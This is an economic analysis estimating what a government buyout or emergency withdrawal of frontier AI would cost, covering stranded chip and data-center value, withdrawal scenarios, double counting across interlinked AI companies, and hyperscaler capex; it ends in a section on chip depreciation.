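# What it would cost to buy out frontier AI, and whether a government could pay

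## What an AI withdrawal would strand and why anyone would pay for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train and sell them. A government that came to see those models as an immediate danger could order an emergency withdrawal, which would require companies to stop training or running them at short notice. The industry has filled buildings with specialized chips, signed contracts lasting up to twenty years and sold shares at prices that assume the business will grow. Much of that would lose its value within days of the order. Whether the government should compensate for some of the loss, and whether it could afford to, depends on how large the loss is. No published estimate of the total appears to exist, so anyone who needs one has to add up the parts, starting with who owns what.

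### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute (computing capacity). Forlini (2026) reports these figures from the prospectus for its stock-market listing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. About 48 cents of each dollar of revenue therefore went to the owners of data centers.

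Most of those owners are hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centers. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parents' chips, so that spending stays within the parent companies.

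The rent repays money the data-center owner spent up front. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, construction labor, and electrical and cooling equipment. If the 48 cents split in the same proportion, 33 cents would go to hardware. The true figure is lower because rent also covers electricity, staff and the owner's profit.

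Much of the hardware money goes to chip designers, above all Nvidia, which own few factories and pay others to make the chips. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the chip's selling price as gross profit, which would put that price near $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, and another $1,100 pays for packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the memory and the processor into one unit. If all 33 cents bought Nvidia chips at that margin, Nvidia would keep 26 and its manufacturers would share 7. A withdrawal would then cost Nvidia about four dollars of gross profit for every dollar of sales that its manufacturers lost.

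| Stage | Main owners | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI; the laboratories inside Google and Meta | Trained models, customers, cash, and contracts that oblige them to rent compute |
| Data-center owners | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, AI chips, rental contracts |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon with chips of their own | Designs, software, unsold chips, customers' orders |
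| Manufacturers | TSMC; the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the server assemblers Foxconn and Wistron | Factories, production lines, materials, designers' orders |

The rows of the table overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a paper from a Vanderbilt University policy center, observes that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies all own parts of one another, so trouble at one can spread quickly to the rest. Contracts also tie these companies together. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have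 made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. A withdrawal would end the revenue at once, but the company would still owe the money unless the contracts, a court or the government released it.

### One server, before and after the order

A hypothetical firm's only asset is an AI server that it bought a year ago for $400,000, expects to last four years, and rents to an AI company. The firm writes off a quarter of the price each year, so the server's book value (its cost less the depreciation recorded so far) is now $300,000.

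A buyer would care more about what the server will earn. Suppose it brings in $150,000 a year, after electricity and staff, for three more years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 10% a year the three payments are worth $136,000, $124,000 and $113,000. The server is worth $373,000 if AI continues.

Then the government orders the withdrawal. The firm could sell the server for $80,000 in a market crowded with other sellers, or rent it to weather forecasters for $40,000 a year after costs, which is worth $99,000 today. It takes the better offer. The $99,000 is the salvage value: what an asset would still fetch, or earn in another use, after the withdrawal. Stranded value is the difference between the server's worth with AI and its worth without, here $274,000. In symbols, with *r* for the discount rate and *t* for the number of years from now:

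stranded value = sum over all years of (profit if AI continues − profit after the withdrawal) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Actual salvage values could be higher or lower than a quarter of the original worth. Many AI chips are already used for work other than frontier AI, which could keep values up. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI doubts that their frontier laboratories use even half of it. But the owners of servers idled by an order would all compete for the same few alternative customers, which would push prices down.

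Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. It applies to a whole company, unlike the terms above, which apply to individual assets. Suppose the firm owes a bank $200,000, has $20,000 in cash, and has shares worth $193,000. Its enterprise value is $373,000, the same as the value of its server, because the server is its only business asset. After the order, the firm has a $99,000 server and $20,000 in cash against its $200,000 debt. The shareholders lose all $193,000, and the bank recovers only $119,000, losing $81,000. Together they lose $274,000, which is also the server's loss in value, so adding the drop in enterprise value to the drop in the server's value would count one loss twice.

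The compensation bill is the part of the stranded value that the government pays. The government could pay the full $274,000, only the $201,000 that the firm had sunk and not yet recovered (book value less salvage value), or nothing. The law limits that choice, and the limits vary by country.

### How climate economists count a stranded asset

This method developed in debates about coal, oil and gas. In 2011, *Unburnable Carbon*, by the research group Carbon Tracker, estimated that the world could emit another 565 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2050 and keep an 80% chance of holding warming to 2°C. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would release 2,795 billion tons, so only a fifth could be burned within that limit. Spread evenly, the limit would strand up to 80% of the reserves of the 200 largest listed coal, oil and gas companies. The result was in tons, and Carbon Tracker acknowledged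 that nobody had yet worked out what it meant for investors. A follow-up with the London School of Economics found that companies had spent $674 billion in a single year on finding and developing more reserves, according to CCCEP's *$674 billion annual spend on ‘unburnable’ fossil fuel assets* (2013).

Estimating the loss requires one forecast of what investors expected and another of what they will get. In 2018 Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets*, multiplied price by quantity in each forecast and added up the shortfall in sales to 2035. They assumed that investors had believed the International Energy Agency's projections, but that governments then adopted strict climate policy and low-cost producers sold as fast as they could. The loss came to $12 trillion, or $4 trillion discounted at 10% a year. When they replaced the agency's projections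 with their own lower forecast of demand, it fell to $9 trillion, or $3 trillion discounted. A quarter of the loss therefore depended on what investors were assumed to have believed, which Mercure and colleagues concede no one can know. An estimate for AI would have the same weakness, and probably a worse case of it, because opinions about AI's future earnings differ so widely.

Lost sales also overstate what owners lose, because an idle oil field no longer has to pay wages or suppliers. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden et al., 2022) compares expected profits at 43,439 oil and gas sites before and after a change in climate policy, over fifteen years and at a discount rate of 6%. This is the server calculation on a world scale, and it put lost profits at $1.4 trillion. Lost revenue was on average four times as large,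 so an estimate that confuses the two can be wrong by a factor of four.

They then traced the loss through 1.8 million companies to the people and governments that ultimately bore it. Sites in the rich countries of the OECD accounted for 39% of the loss, but owners in those countries bore about 55% of it. Governments bore 34% of the total and private individuals more than half. In 239 companies the loss exceeded shareholders' equity, which left lenders exposed like the bank that financed the server. A government deciding whom to compensate for an AI withdrawal would need to trace losses in a similar way, because the company that owns a data center may not be the one that bears the loss.

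AI chips have much shorter lives than fossil fuel assets. At the production rates that Mercure and colleagues assume, oil reserves would last 44 years, gas 62 and coal 122, and an oil well works for 15 to 30 years. Companies have to replace AI chips every three to five years, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide with no named author. This short life makes the chips' present value less sensitive to the discount rate. Cutting the rate from 10% to 6% raises the value of thirty years of level income by 46%, but raises the value of the server's three years by only 7%. The short life also makes the date of the withdrawal order matter a great deal. A year from now the server will have two years of income left and be worth $260,000 even if AI continues, a drop of 30%. Across the industry, the stranded value of chips depends mainly on what companies bought in the last few years, and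 it would shrink fast if they stopped buying. Buildings and power equipment hold their value for longer, but they account for less of the spending.

### Whether to pay at all

A buyout gives owners a reason to stop fighting. Those who face a total loss will lobby and sue, and in an emergency the weeks this takes may matter more than the money. In oil and gas, Semieniuk and Holden write, investors in rich countries gain by slowing the transition, and the wealthiest tenth of American households, who would bear about 82% of the US loss, have the political influence to try. Payment also spreads a loss that might otherwise fall on savers and lenders and do further damage. Ramzanali points out that much of the private lending behind data centers draws on pension funds, life insurance and retirement accounts. In the oil and gas study, up to $681 billion of losses could pass through financial firms,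 compared with the $250 billion to $500 billion of bad housing assets that set off the crisis of 2007–2008. A government that refused to compensate AI's owners might have to rescue their lenders instead. Semieniuk and Holden estimate that full compensation for oil and gas would cost most rich countries no more than 1–2% of a year's GDP. They show that owners have a motive to resist but do not test whether the promise of payment would weaken it.

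However, a buyout would pay the people who built the hazard, and the prospect of one encourages them to build more of it. If owners are sure of being compensated for whatever a withdrawal order destroys, the risk of an order won't deter them from buying more servers, and each purchase adds to the bill. Semieniuk and Holden warn of the same effect in oil and gas, where investors who expect a rescue may keep drilling after they have stopped believing in the demand, and draw in less careful investors. If AI shares are as unevenly held as oil shares, much of the money would also go from taxpayers to people richer than they are. The owners would also find it hard to claim they were surprised, since Anthropic mentioned existential risk in its prospectus, though only briefly by Mowshowitz's reading. Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse AI companies and their financiers any bailout, and to attach public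 benefits, such as a government shareholding, to any relief it does grant. But he is considering a market crash, in which investors lose a bet they chose to make. Owners would have a stronger claim to be paid in a withdrawal, because the government itself would destroy the value of their business, perhaps while it was doing well.

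## Defining the withdrawal and counting each loss once

The size of the loss depends on what the government orders companies to stop, where the order applies, how long it lasts, and the date used to value the assets. Comparing two estimates is useful only if they match on these points. An estimate also has to count each loss only once. AI companies buy from one another, lend to one another and own one another's shares, so adding up their sales, contracts and share prices counts much of the money two or three times.

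### What stops, where, for how long and from what date

The narrowest order would ban the training of new models and let companies go on selling the ones they have. OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for research and training and the rest for inference (running finished models for customers), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A training ban would idle about half its chips but would not affect its sales at first. If OpenAI could get out of the rental contracts for those chips, its profits would rise for a while. But shareholders would lose the income from models the company could no longer build. A broader order would also withdraw the models now in use, which would end sales at once. The broadest would shut down all large AI computing, including the systems that pick advertisements and recommend videos.

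An order from Washington would reach most of the industry. The five companies with the most computing power for frontier AI are all American, and so are the hyperscalers that own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. A U.S. buyout can't reach Chinese companies, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

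A pause costs the owner of a chip much less than a permanent ban. The hypothetical server in the previous section earned $150,000 a year from AI and could earn $40,000 from weather forecasters. A one-year pause would cost its owner $110,000 of income, worth $100,000 today, compared with $274,000 for a permanent ban. An AI company, though, could lose far more than a year's sales. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the gap is similar for other skills and open-weight developers keep working, a company that returned after a year would find its customers using cheap alternatives at least as good as the model it had withdrawn.

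The valuation date matters because the industry is growing fast. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, again by Epoch AI's count, so about three-fifths of the capacity at the end of that year was new. An estimate based on the chips that existed in December 2025 would miss most of what a government would be retiring a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped chips with a tenth of the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

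Share prices can understate the loss because they fall when investors think an order is possible. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if AI continues and nothing after an uncompensated withdrawal. If investors see a one-in-five chance of such an order, its shares should trade at about $80 billion. Compensation at that price would be $20 billion less than the loss, and a government could reduce the compensation it owes by hinting at an order for a few weeks before issuing it. The valuation date should therefore come before investors took the threat seriously.

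### Three scenarios

| Scenario | What happens | What keeps some value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Frontier AI companies stop training models and stop selling access to them, including through other companies' clouds | AI chips that find other users; buildings and power equipment; AI that is not frontier AI |
| B | As in A, and owners also retire the AI chip fleet | Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment; chips as scrap or spare parts |
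| C | The government buys out all AI-related business value | Businesses that do not depend on AI |

All three scenarios assume a permanent US government order that binds American companies wherever they operate, and all use late-2026 asset prices from before any news of the order. Each scenario includes the losses of the one before it, so adding their totals would count some losses more than once.

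In scenario A, a data-center owner loses its frontier tenants but keeps its chips and can look for new tenants. In scenario B, the owner also loses the chips, regardless of who is using them. Scenario C adds the profits that investors expect from AI products, chips and data centers that do not exist yet, so it is likely to be the largest by a wide margin. Scenario C includes foreign suppliers such as TSMC because they would also lose AI business, whether or not the US government paid them.

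The boundary of scenario A is harder to draw than it appears in the table. Google sells its Gemini models directly and also uses them in its search engine, and Meta's researchers may work on both chatbots and advertising. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that it has no firm definition of frontier use and cannot cleanly separate the work of Google's and Meta's laboratories from the companies' core businesses. A government drafting an order would have to decide what it covered, and every product it exempted would reduce the loss.

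### How much computing scenario A leaves alone

Scenario A would have left about three-fifths of the world's AI computing untouched at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures computing in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Its estimates for the five developers in December 2025 are as follows, with shares calculated from a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

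| Developer | Computing used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

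The world total is uncertain because some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then were still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay by Josh You, puts the number in operation at about 16 million if chips take three months to go into service and 12 million if they take six. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Josh You thinks it was probably under half.

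The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of the five. It is based on the company's disclosure that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI got nearly the same figure, 1.64 million, when it used OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion instead. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the parent company's chips each one uses. Its range is about a third to two-thirds for Google and a third to four-fifths for Meta. The table probably also omits the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Scenario A would stop those too. Including them might raise OpenAI's figure by a quarter, which would bring the five developers' share to 41%.

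Smaller developers use the remaining chips to run language models, cloud customers use them to run open-weight models, and others use them to generate images or do research in biology and robotics. A large share of the chips runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Meta credits these systems with much of the recent growth in its advertising business, which takes in more than $200 billion a year. Scenario A would spare these systems, but Scenario B would shut them down, destroying income that has little to do with the danger the government was trying to remove. An estimate of Scenario B's cost that covers only the price of the chips omits that income.

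The gap between A and B is also narrowing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing grows in line with their spending, and the other three developers keep pace with the world's 2.6-fold growth, the five would use about 18 million of the world's 42 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 44%. Allowing for chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year would raise the share to 51%. So an order at the end of 2026 would leave roughly half of the world's AI computing alone, and a later one would probably leave less. You calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held a fifth of the total and grew a third faster than everyone else, their share would double in two and a half years.

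Chips not covered by the order could still lose value. In May 2026, You wrote that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30%, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If those two stopped renting, their chips would return to the market and rents would fall for every owner, including those who had never dealt with a frontier company. However, on each chip that stayed rented, the remaining customers would save exactly what the owner lost. Owners might sue over the fall in rents, but it moves money from one group to another and does not belong in a total for the whole economy.

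### Following one payment through the chain

Each estimate starts from the formula already used for the server, written here without the year-by-year sum:

stranded value = value if AI continues − value after the withdrawal

The second term includes salvage value. The formula is easy to apply to one server with one owner. It is harder to apply to each of several companies in a chain without counting the same dollar more than once.

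In a simple example, a lab trains a model on chips it rents from a landlord. All amounts are present values. Customers will pay the lab $200. The lab will pay $130 in rent and $20 in other costs, such as wages, that it can avoid if it closes. The landlord has already spent $100 on the chips and could salvage them for $30.

A hurried analyst might list everything that seems to be at stake: $100 of chips, $130 of rent, $50 of profit at the lab and $200 of sales. That comes to $480, more than three times the true loss. The landlord's chips are valuable because they earn the rent, so the chips and the rent are two measures of one asset. The lab pays the rent out of its sales, and its profit is whatever remains of those sales after costs. Applying the formula to each owner gives a different answer:

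| Owner | Value if AI continues | Value after the withdrawal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 200 − 130 − 20 = $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Landlord | $130 | $30 | $100 |
| Both | $180 | $30 | $150 |

Subtracting the avoided costs and salvage from what customers pay confirms the result: 200 − 20 − 30 = $150. Rent cancels out because one owner pays it to the other. The check works for a chain of any length, but it relies on the $20 being truly avoidable, which means that the lab's employees find equally good jobs elsewhere. If they don't, they bear part of the $20 as a further loss.

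The answer doesn't include the $100 that the landlord paid for the chips, because that money is gone whether or not AI continues. It would matter only if the government chose to compensate owners for past costs, in which case the landlord could claim $70 after salvage.

Contracts change who bears the loss but not the total. If the rental agreement remains in force after the order and the lab has enough cash to honor it, the lab loses its $50 of profit and pays $130 for chips it can't use, a loss of $180. The landlord collects the full rent and the $30 of salvage, so it gains $30, and together they still lose $150. If the lab has no cash, it goes bankrupt and the landlord loses $100, which is the $130 of rent less the $30 of salvage. An analyst who added the lab's unpaid rent to the landlord's lost rent would count the same $130 twice.

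### Double counts in the real accounts

Capital spending is the easiest place to go wrong because the sums are so large. AI capital spending was expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and much of that money becomes revenue for Nvidia and other suppliers. To avoid counting it twice, the estimate must separate sales made before the valuation date from those still to come. If a chip has already been sold, its designer has earned the profit and the chip counts as part of the landlord's loss. If it has not, the designer loses the profit but the landlord keeps its money.

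In the lab and landlord example, suppose the landlord has not yet bought the $100 of chips, and the designer would keep $80 of the price, about the share Nvidia keeps. A withdrawal would then cost the designer $80, the landlord $30 (its rent minus the price of the chips) and the lab $50, for a total of $160. Adding the landlord's canceled $100 purchase would wrongly raise the total to $260, because the landlord still has that money.

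Sales of AI models also pass through more than one company. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that these sales made up about 44% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI used to record only its 20% share of what Microsoft's customers paid for its models, and it has received no share since April 2026. Adding Anthropic's revenue to what the cloud companies earn from Anthropic counts both the cut and the rent twice.

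The difference in bookkeeping may have moved share prices in October 2026. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the figure of about $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. Investors had apparently scaled OpenAI's revenue up to match Anthropic's way of counting. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's fell 6%, and those of Intel, Super Micro, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia fell between 3% and 6%. *Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), documents this sequence but doesn't claim that the report caused the falls. If it did, then all seven share prices had included profits that would ultimately come from OpenAI's customers. Those profits can correctly be added together, like the lab's $50 and the landlord's $100, but all the prices have to come from the same day. A total that combined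 Oracle's price from October 7 with OpenAI's revenue from October 9 could include an Oracle price based on the $70 billion figure alongside OpenAI's revenue at the $50 billion figure.

AI companies also rent chips to one another. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and agreed to rent others to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Google also rents chips to Anthropic. A list of each company's lost rental income would therefore include money that some of them had been paying to each other. Purchase commitments can be counted twice in a similar way, because they also appear in the supplier's backlog, the signed orders it has yet to fill. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 is a liability for Anthropic and future revenue for Google, so an estimate should include it only once.

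Shareholdings cause a less obvious form of double counting. At the price of its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, and the market values of Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, already include those stakes. Adding the three companies' market values together would therefore count about $308 billion twice. Valuing Anthropic in full and subtracting the stakes from Amazon's and Alphabet's market values avoids this.

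Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic have to be valued share by share. Lichtenberg puts them at a combined 28%, but taking 28% of the $1.5 trillion headline valuation gives $420 billion, which overstates their value by $112 billion. This is presumably because the valuation includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for employees, while the percentages do not. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into another $128 billion of shares at the listing price, though a 12% limit on its stake currently prevents it from converting most of them. The notes are debt until Amazon converts them, and an analyst should count them as either debt or shares, not both.

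Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares at the listing, in a private sale that raised $26 billion. Customers take stakes in their suppliers as well. OpenAI has agreed to become one of AMD's largest shareholders, DW reports. Working from profits instead of share prices has the same problem. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's holdings in private companies added $62.9 billion to its reported profits, mostly from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its own Anthropic stake. An estimate of what either company earns from AI has to exclude these gains, or it will count Anthropic's expected future earnings twice.

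Borrowing is the hardest of these overlaps to trace. Some technology companies have a separate legal entity build a data center with money from private lenders and insurers, then lease it from that entity. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, calls this "shadow borrowing" because most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet. One building can then appear as an asset of the entity, a loan on an insurer's books and a lease commitment in the technology company's accounts. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports that the BIS has also warned of "the same asset being pledged multiple times". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* advises against using its ownership figures for financial purposes, partly because outside investors own some of the chips jointly with the company that runs them. An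 analyst estimating scenario B can take the number of chips from Epoch AI, but has to read the loan and lease agreements to find out who would lose the money.

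## Valuing data centers and the chips in them

Data centers and their chips are the easiest part of the loss to measure, because the largest owners publish quarterly figures for what they spend on them. Past spending, adjusted for the age of the assets, gives a fair first estimate of what they are worth if AI continues. Their value after a withdrawal is much harder to estimate, because nobody has tried to sell half the world's AI chips at once.

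### What the owners have spent

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' annual capex at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to $1.1 trillion. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives the same total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, so Vanguard's figures almost certainly cover the same five companies.

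The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, but company guidance supports it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. That leaves $37 billion to $57 billion of the 2026 figure for Oracle.

Forecasts for 2027 range from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, partly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach $1 trillion between them. The analyst consensus in Vanguard's chart is that the five hyperscalers will spend about $1.1 trillion, then $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings, which adds SpaceX, expects investment to pass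 $1.3 trillion by 2027. The highest forecast is from the research firm TrendForce, which counts nine companies, including the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Vanguard's and TrendForce's spending figures should not be combined. Subtracting Vanguard's total for five companies from TrendForce's total for nine would imply that Chinese spending rose from about $49 billion in 2025 to $180 billion in 2026. More likely, the two sources count the American companies' spending differently.

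Some of the growth in capex comes from higher prices rather than more machines. TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% because servers were getting more expensive, parts were scarce and some suppliers wanted payment in advance, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Advance payments count as capex before the buyer receives any chips.

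### From spending to book value

The perpetual inventory method turns yearly spending into an estimate of what is left. National statisticians use it to measure a country's stock of buildings and machines. The analyst splits each year's spending by type of asset, writes off the part that has aged away, and adds up the remainder:

value left = sum over past years of capex × (1 − age ÷ useful life)

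An asset older than its useful life counts as zero.

According to Alphabet's disclosures, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally writes off over six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Epoch AI's figures for construction costs give a similar split of 68% to 32%. The table below uses Alphabet's percentages for all five companies and assumes a 20-year life for buildings and their power and cooling equipment. It also assumes that companies spend evenly through the year, so at the end of 2026 that year's purchases are on average six months old.

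In 2025, for example, the five companies spent $416 billion, 65% of it ($270 billion) on equipment. By the end of 2026 that equipment is 1.5 years old. It has three-quarters of its value left ($203 billion) if its useful life is six years, or half ($135 billion) if its useful life is three.

| Year | Capex ($bn) | Equipment bought | Left, six-year life | Left, three-year life | Buildings bought | Left, 20-year life |
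|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | 85 | 7 | 0 | 46 | 33 |
| 2022 | 159 | 103 | 26 | 0 | 56 | 43 |
| 2023 | 154 | 100 | 42 | 0 | 54 | 44 |
| 2024 | 241 | 157 | 91 | 26 | 84 | 74 |
| 2025 | 416 | 270 | 203 | 135 | 146 | 135 |
| 2026 | 777 | 505 | 463 | 421 | 272 | 265 |
| Total | 1,878 | 1,221 | 832 | 582 | 657 | 594 |

Equipment and buildings together come to $1.43 trillion assuming equipment lasts six years, and $1.18 trillion assuming it lasts three. Using Epoch AI's split instead of Alphabet's changes the six-year total by less than 1%. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

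### Removing what is not AI and adding the other owners

These totals include warehouses, delivery vans and servers that store email. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex. TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 81% of the value of all servers sold in 2027, but that is a worldwide forecast, and applying it to servers bought in 2022 would overstate the AI share.

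Another way to estimate AI spending is to start from what the five companies spent before the boom, an average of $148 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. If their ordinary business still needs $150 billion a year and everything above that is for AI, AI capex is $91 billion in 2024, $266 billion in 2025 and $627 billion in 2026, or 38%, 64% and 81% of each year's total. The same calculation then leaves $866 billion of AI assets with six-year equipment lives and $764 billion with three-year lives.

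The $150 billion estimate for ordinary spending is the weakest input. Amazon's spending outside its cloud division ran at an annual rate of $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so ordinary spending by all five companies has probably grown. If it reached $300 billion in 2026, the six-year figure would fall by about $140 billion. The method also excludes AI chips bought before 2024, but those have lost most of their value.

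Other owners hold a substantial share. The five had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies had just over 5%, by Epoch AI's estimate. That leaves about 24% for CoreWeave, SpaceX and many smaller companies. If their assets cost as much per unit of computing and are about as old, including them raises the five companies' figures by a third:

| Value at the end of 2026 ($bn) | Five hyperscalers, all assets | Five hyperscalers, AI only | All owners outside China, AI only |
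|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, six-year life | 832 | 538 | 720 |
| Equipment, three-year life | 582 | 436 | 580 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | 594 | 328 | 440 |
| Total, six-year equipment | 1,426 | 866 | 1,160 |
| Total, three-year equipment | 1,176 | 764 | 1,020 |

The last column is somewhat too high for a US government order, because some of the smaller owners, such as Nebius, are not American. But scaling up by chips leaves out unfinished buildings owned by outside investors. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is not sure that even Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capex.

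Halving the assumed life of the equipment lowers the total by only 12%, because about two-thirds of the five companies' AI assets date from 2026, and six-month-old equipment keeps most of its value under either assumption. Doubling the assumed life of the buildings to 40 years adds $8 billion to the five companies' total. The assumed AI share affects the total more than either lifespan does.

The date of the order has an even bigger effect. If the five companies spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, as analysts expect, their AI assets will grow from $866 billion to about $1.63 trillion by the end of that year, so waiting a year would nearly double this part of the loss.

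### Checking the result against the number of chips

Counting chips is a check that does not rely on company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, apparently up to the end of 2025, and estimates that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, building 10 gigawatts of capacity would cost $440 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total to about $500 billion.

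The capex method gives $357 billion for the five companies' AI spending in 2024 and 2025, before depreciation. Dividing that by their 71% share gives $503 billion for the world. The estimates agree more closely than we should expect from such rough inputs. The 10-gigawatt figure also leaves out the power that the rest of the server uses, so the true cost was probably higher than the result of either check.

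The 2026 figures fit less well. If the world's working AI chips grew from 16 million to 42 million H100-equivalents, owners added 26 million. Nvidia's B200 sells for about $32,000 and does the work of roughly 2.3 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs about $14,000 and the added chips alone cost about $360 billion. TrendForce forecasts that sales of complete AI servers will grow by more than 90% to nearly $920 billion in 2027, which implies just under $485 billion in 2026. The capex method puts the world's spending on AI equipment that year at $574 billion. Networking equipment explains part of the gap, and advance payments and ordinary spending miscounted as AI may explain the rest. The capex method could therefore overstate 2026 equipment by up to about 15%.

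### How long a chip keeps earning

Companies choose the useful lives of the assets in their accounts, within limits that auditors accept. Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave write off servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, according to filings collected in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Amazon cut the life of some of its servers to five years in 2025, citing the pace of AI progress. A longer life spreads the cost over more years, which raises the profits reported now.

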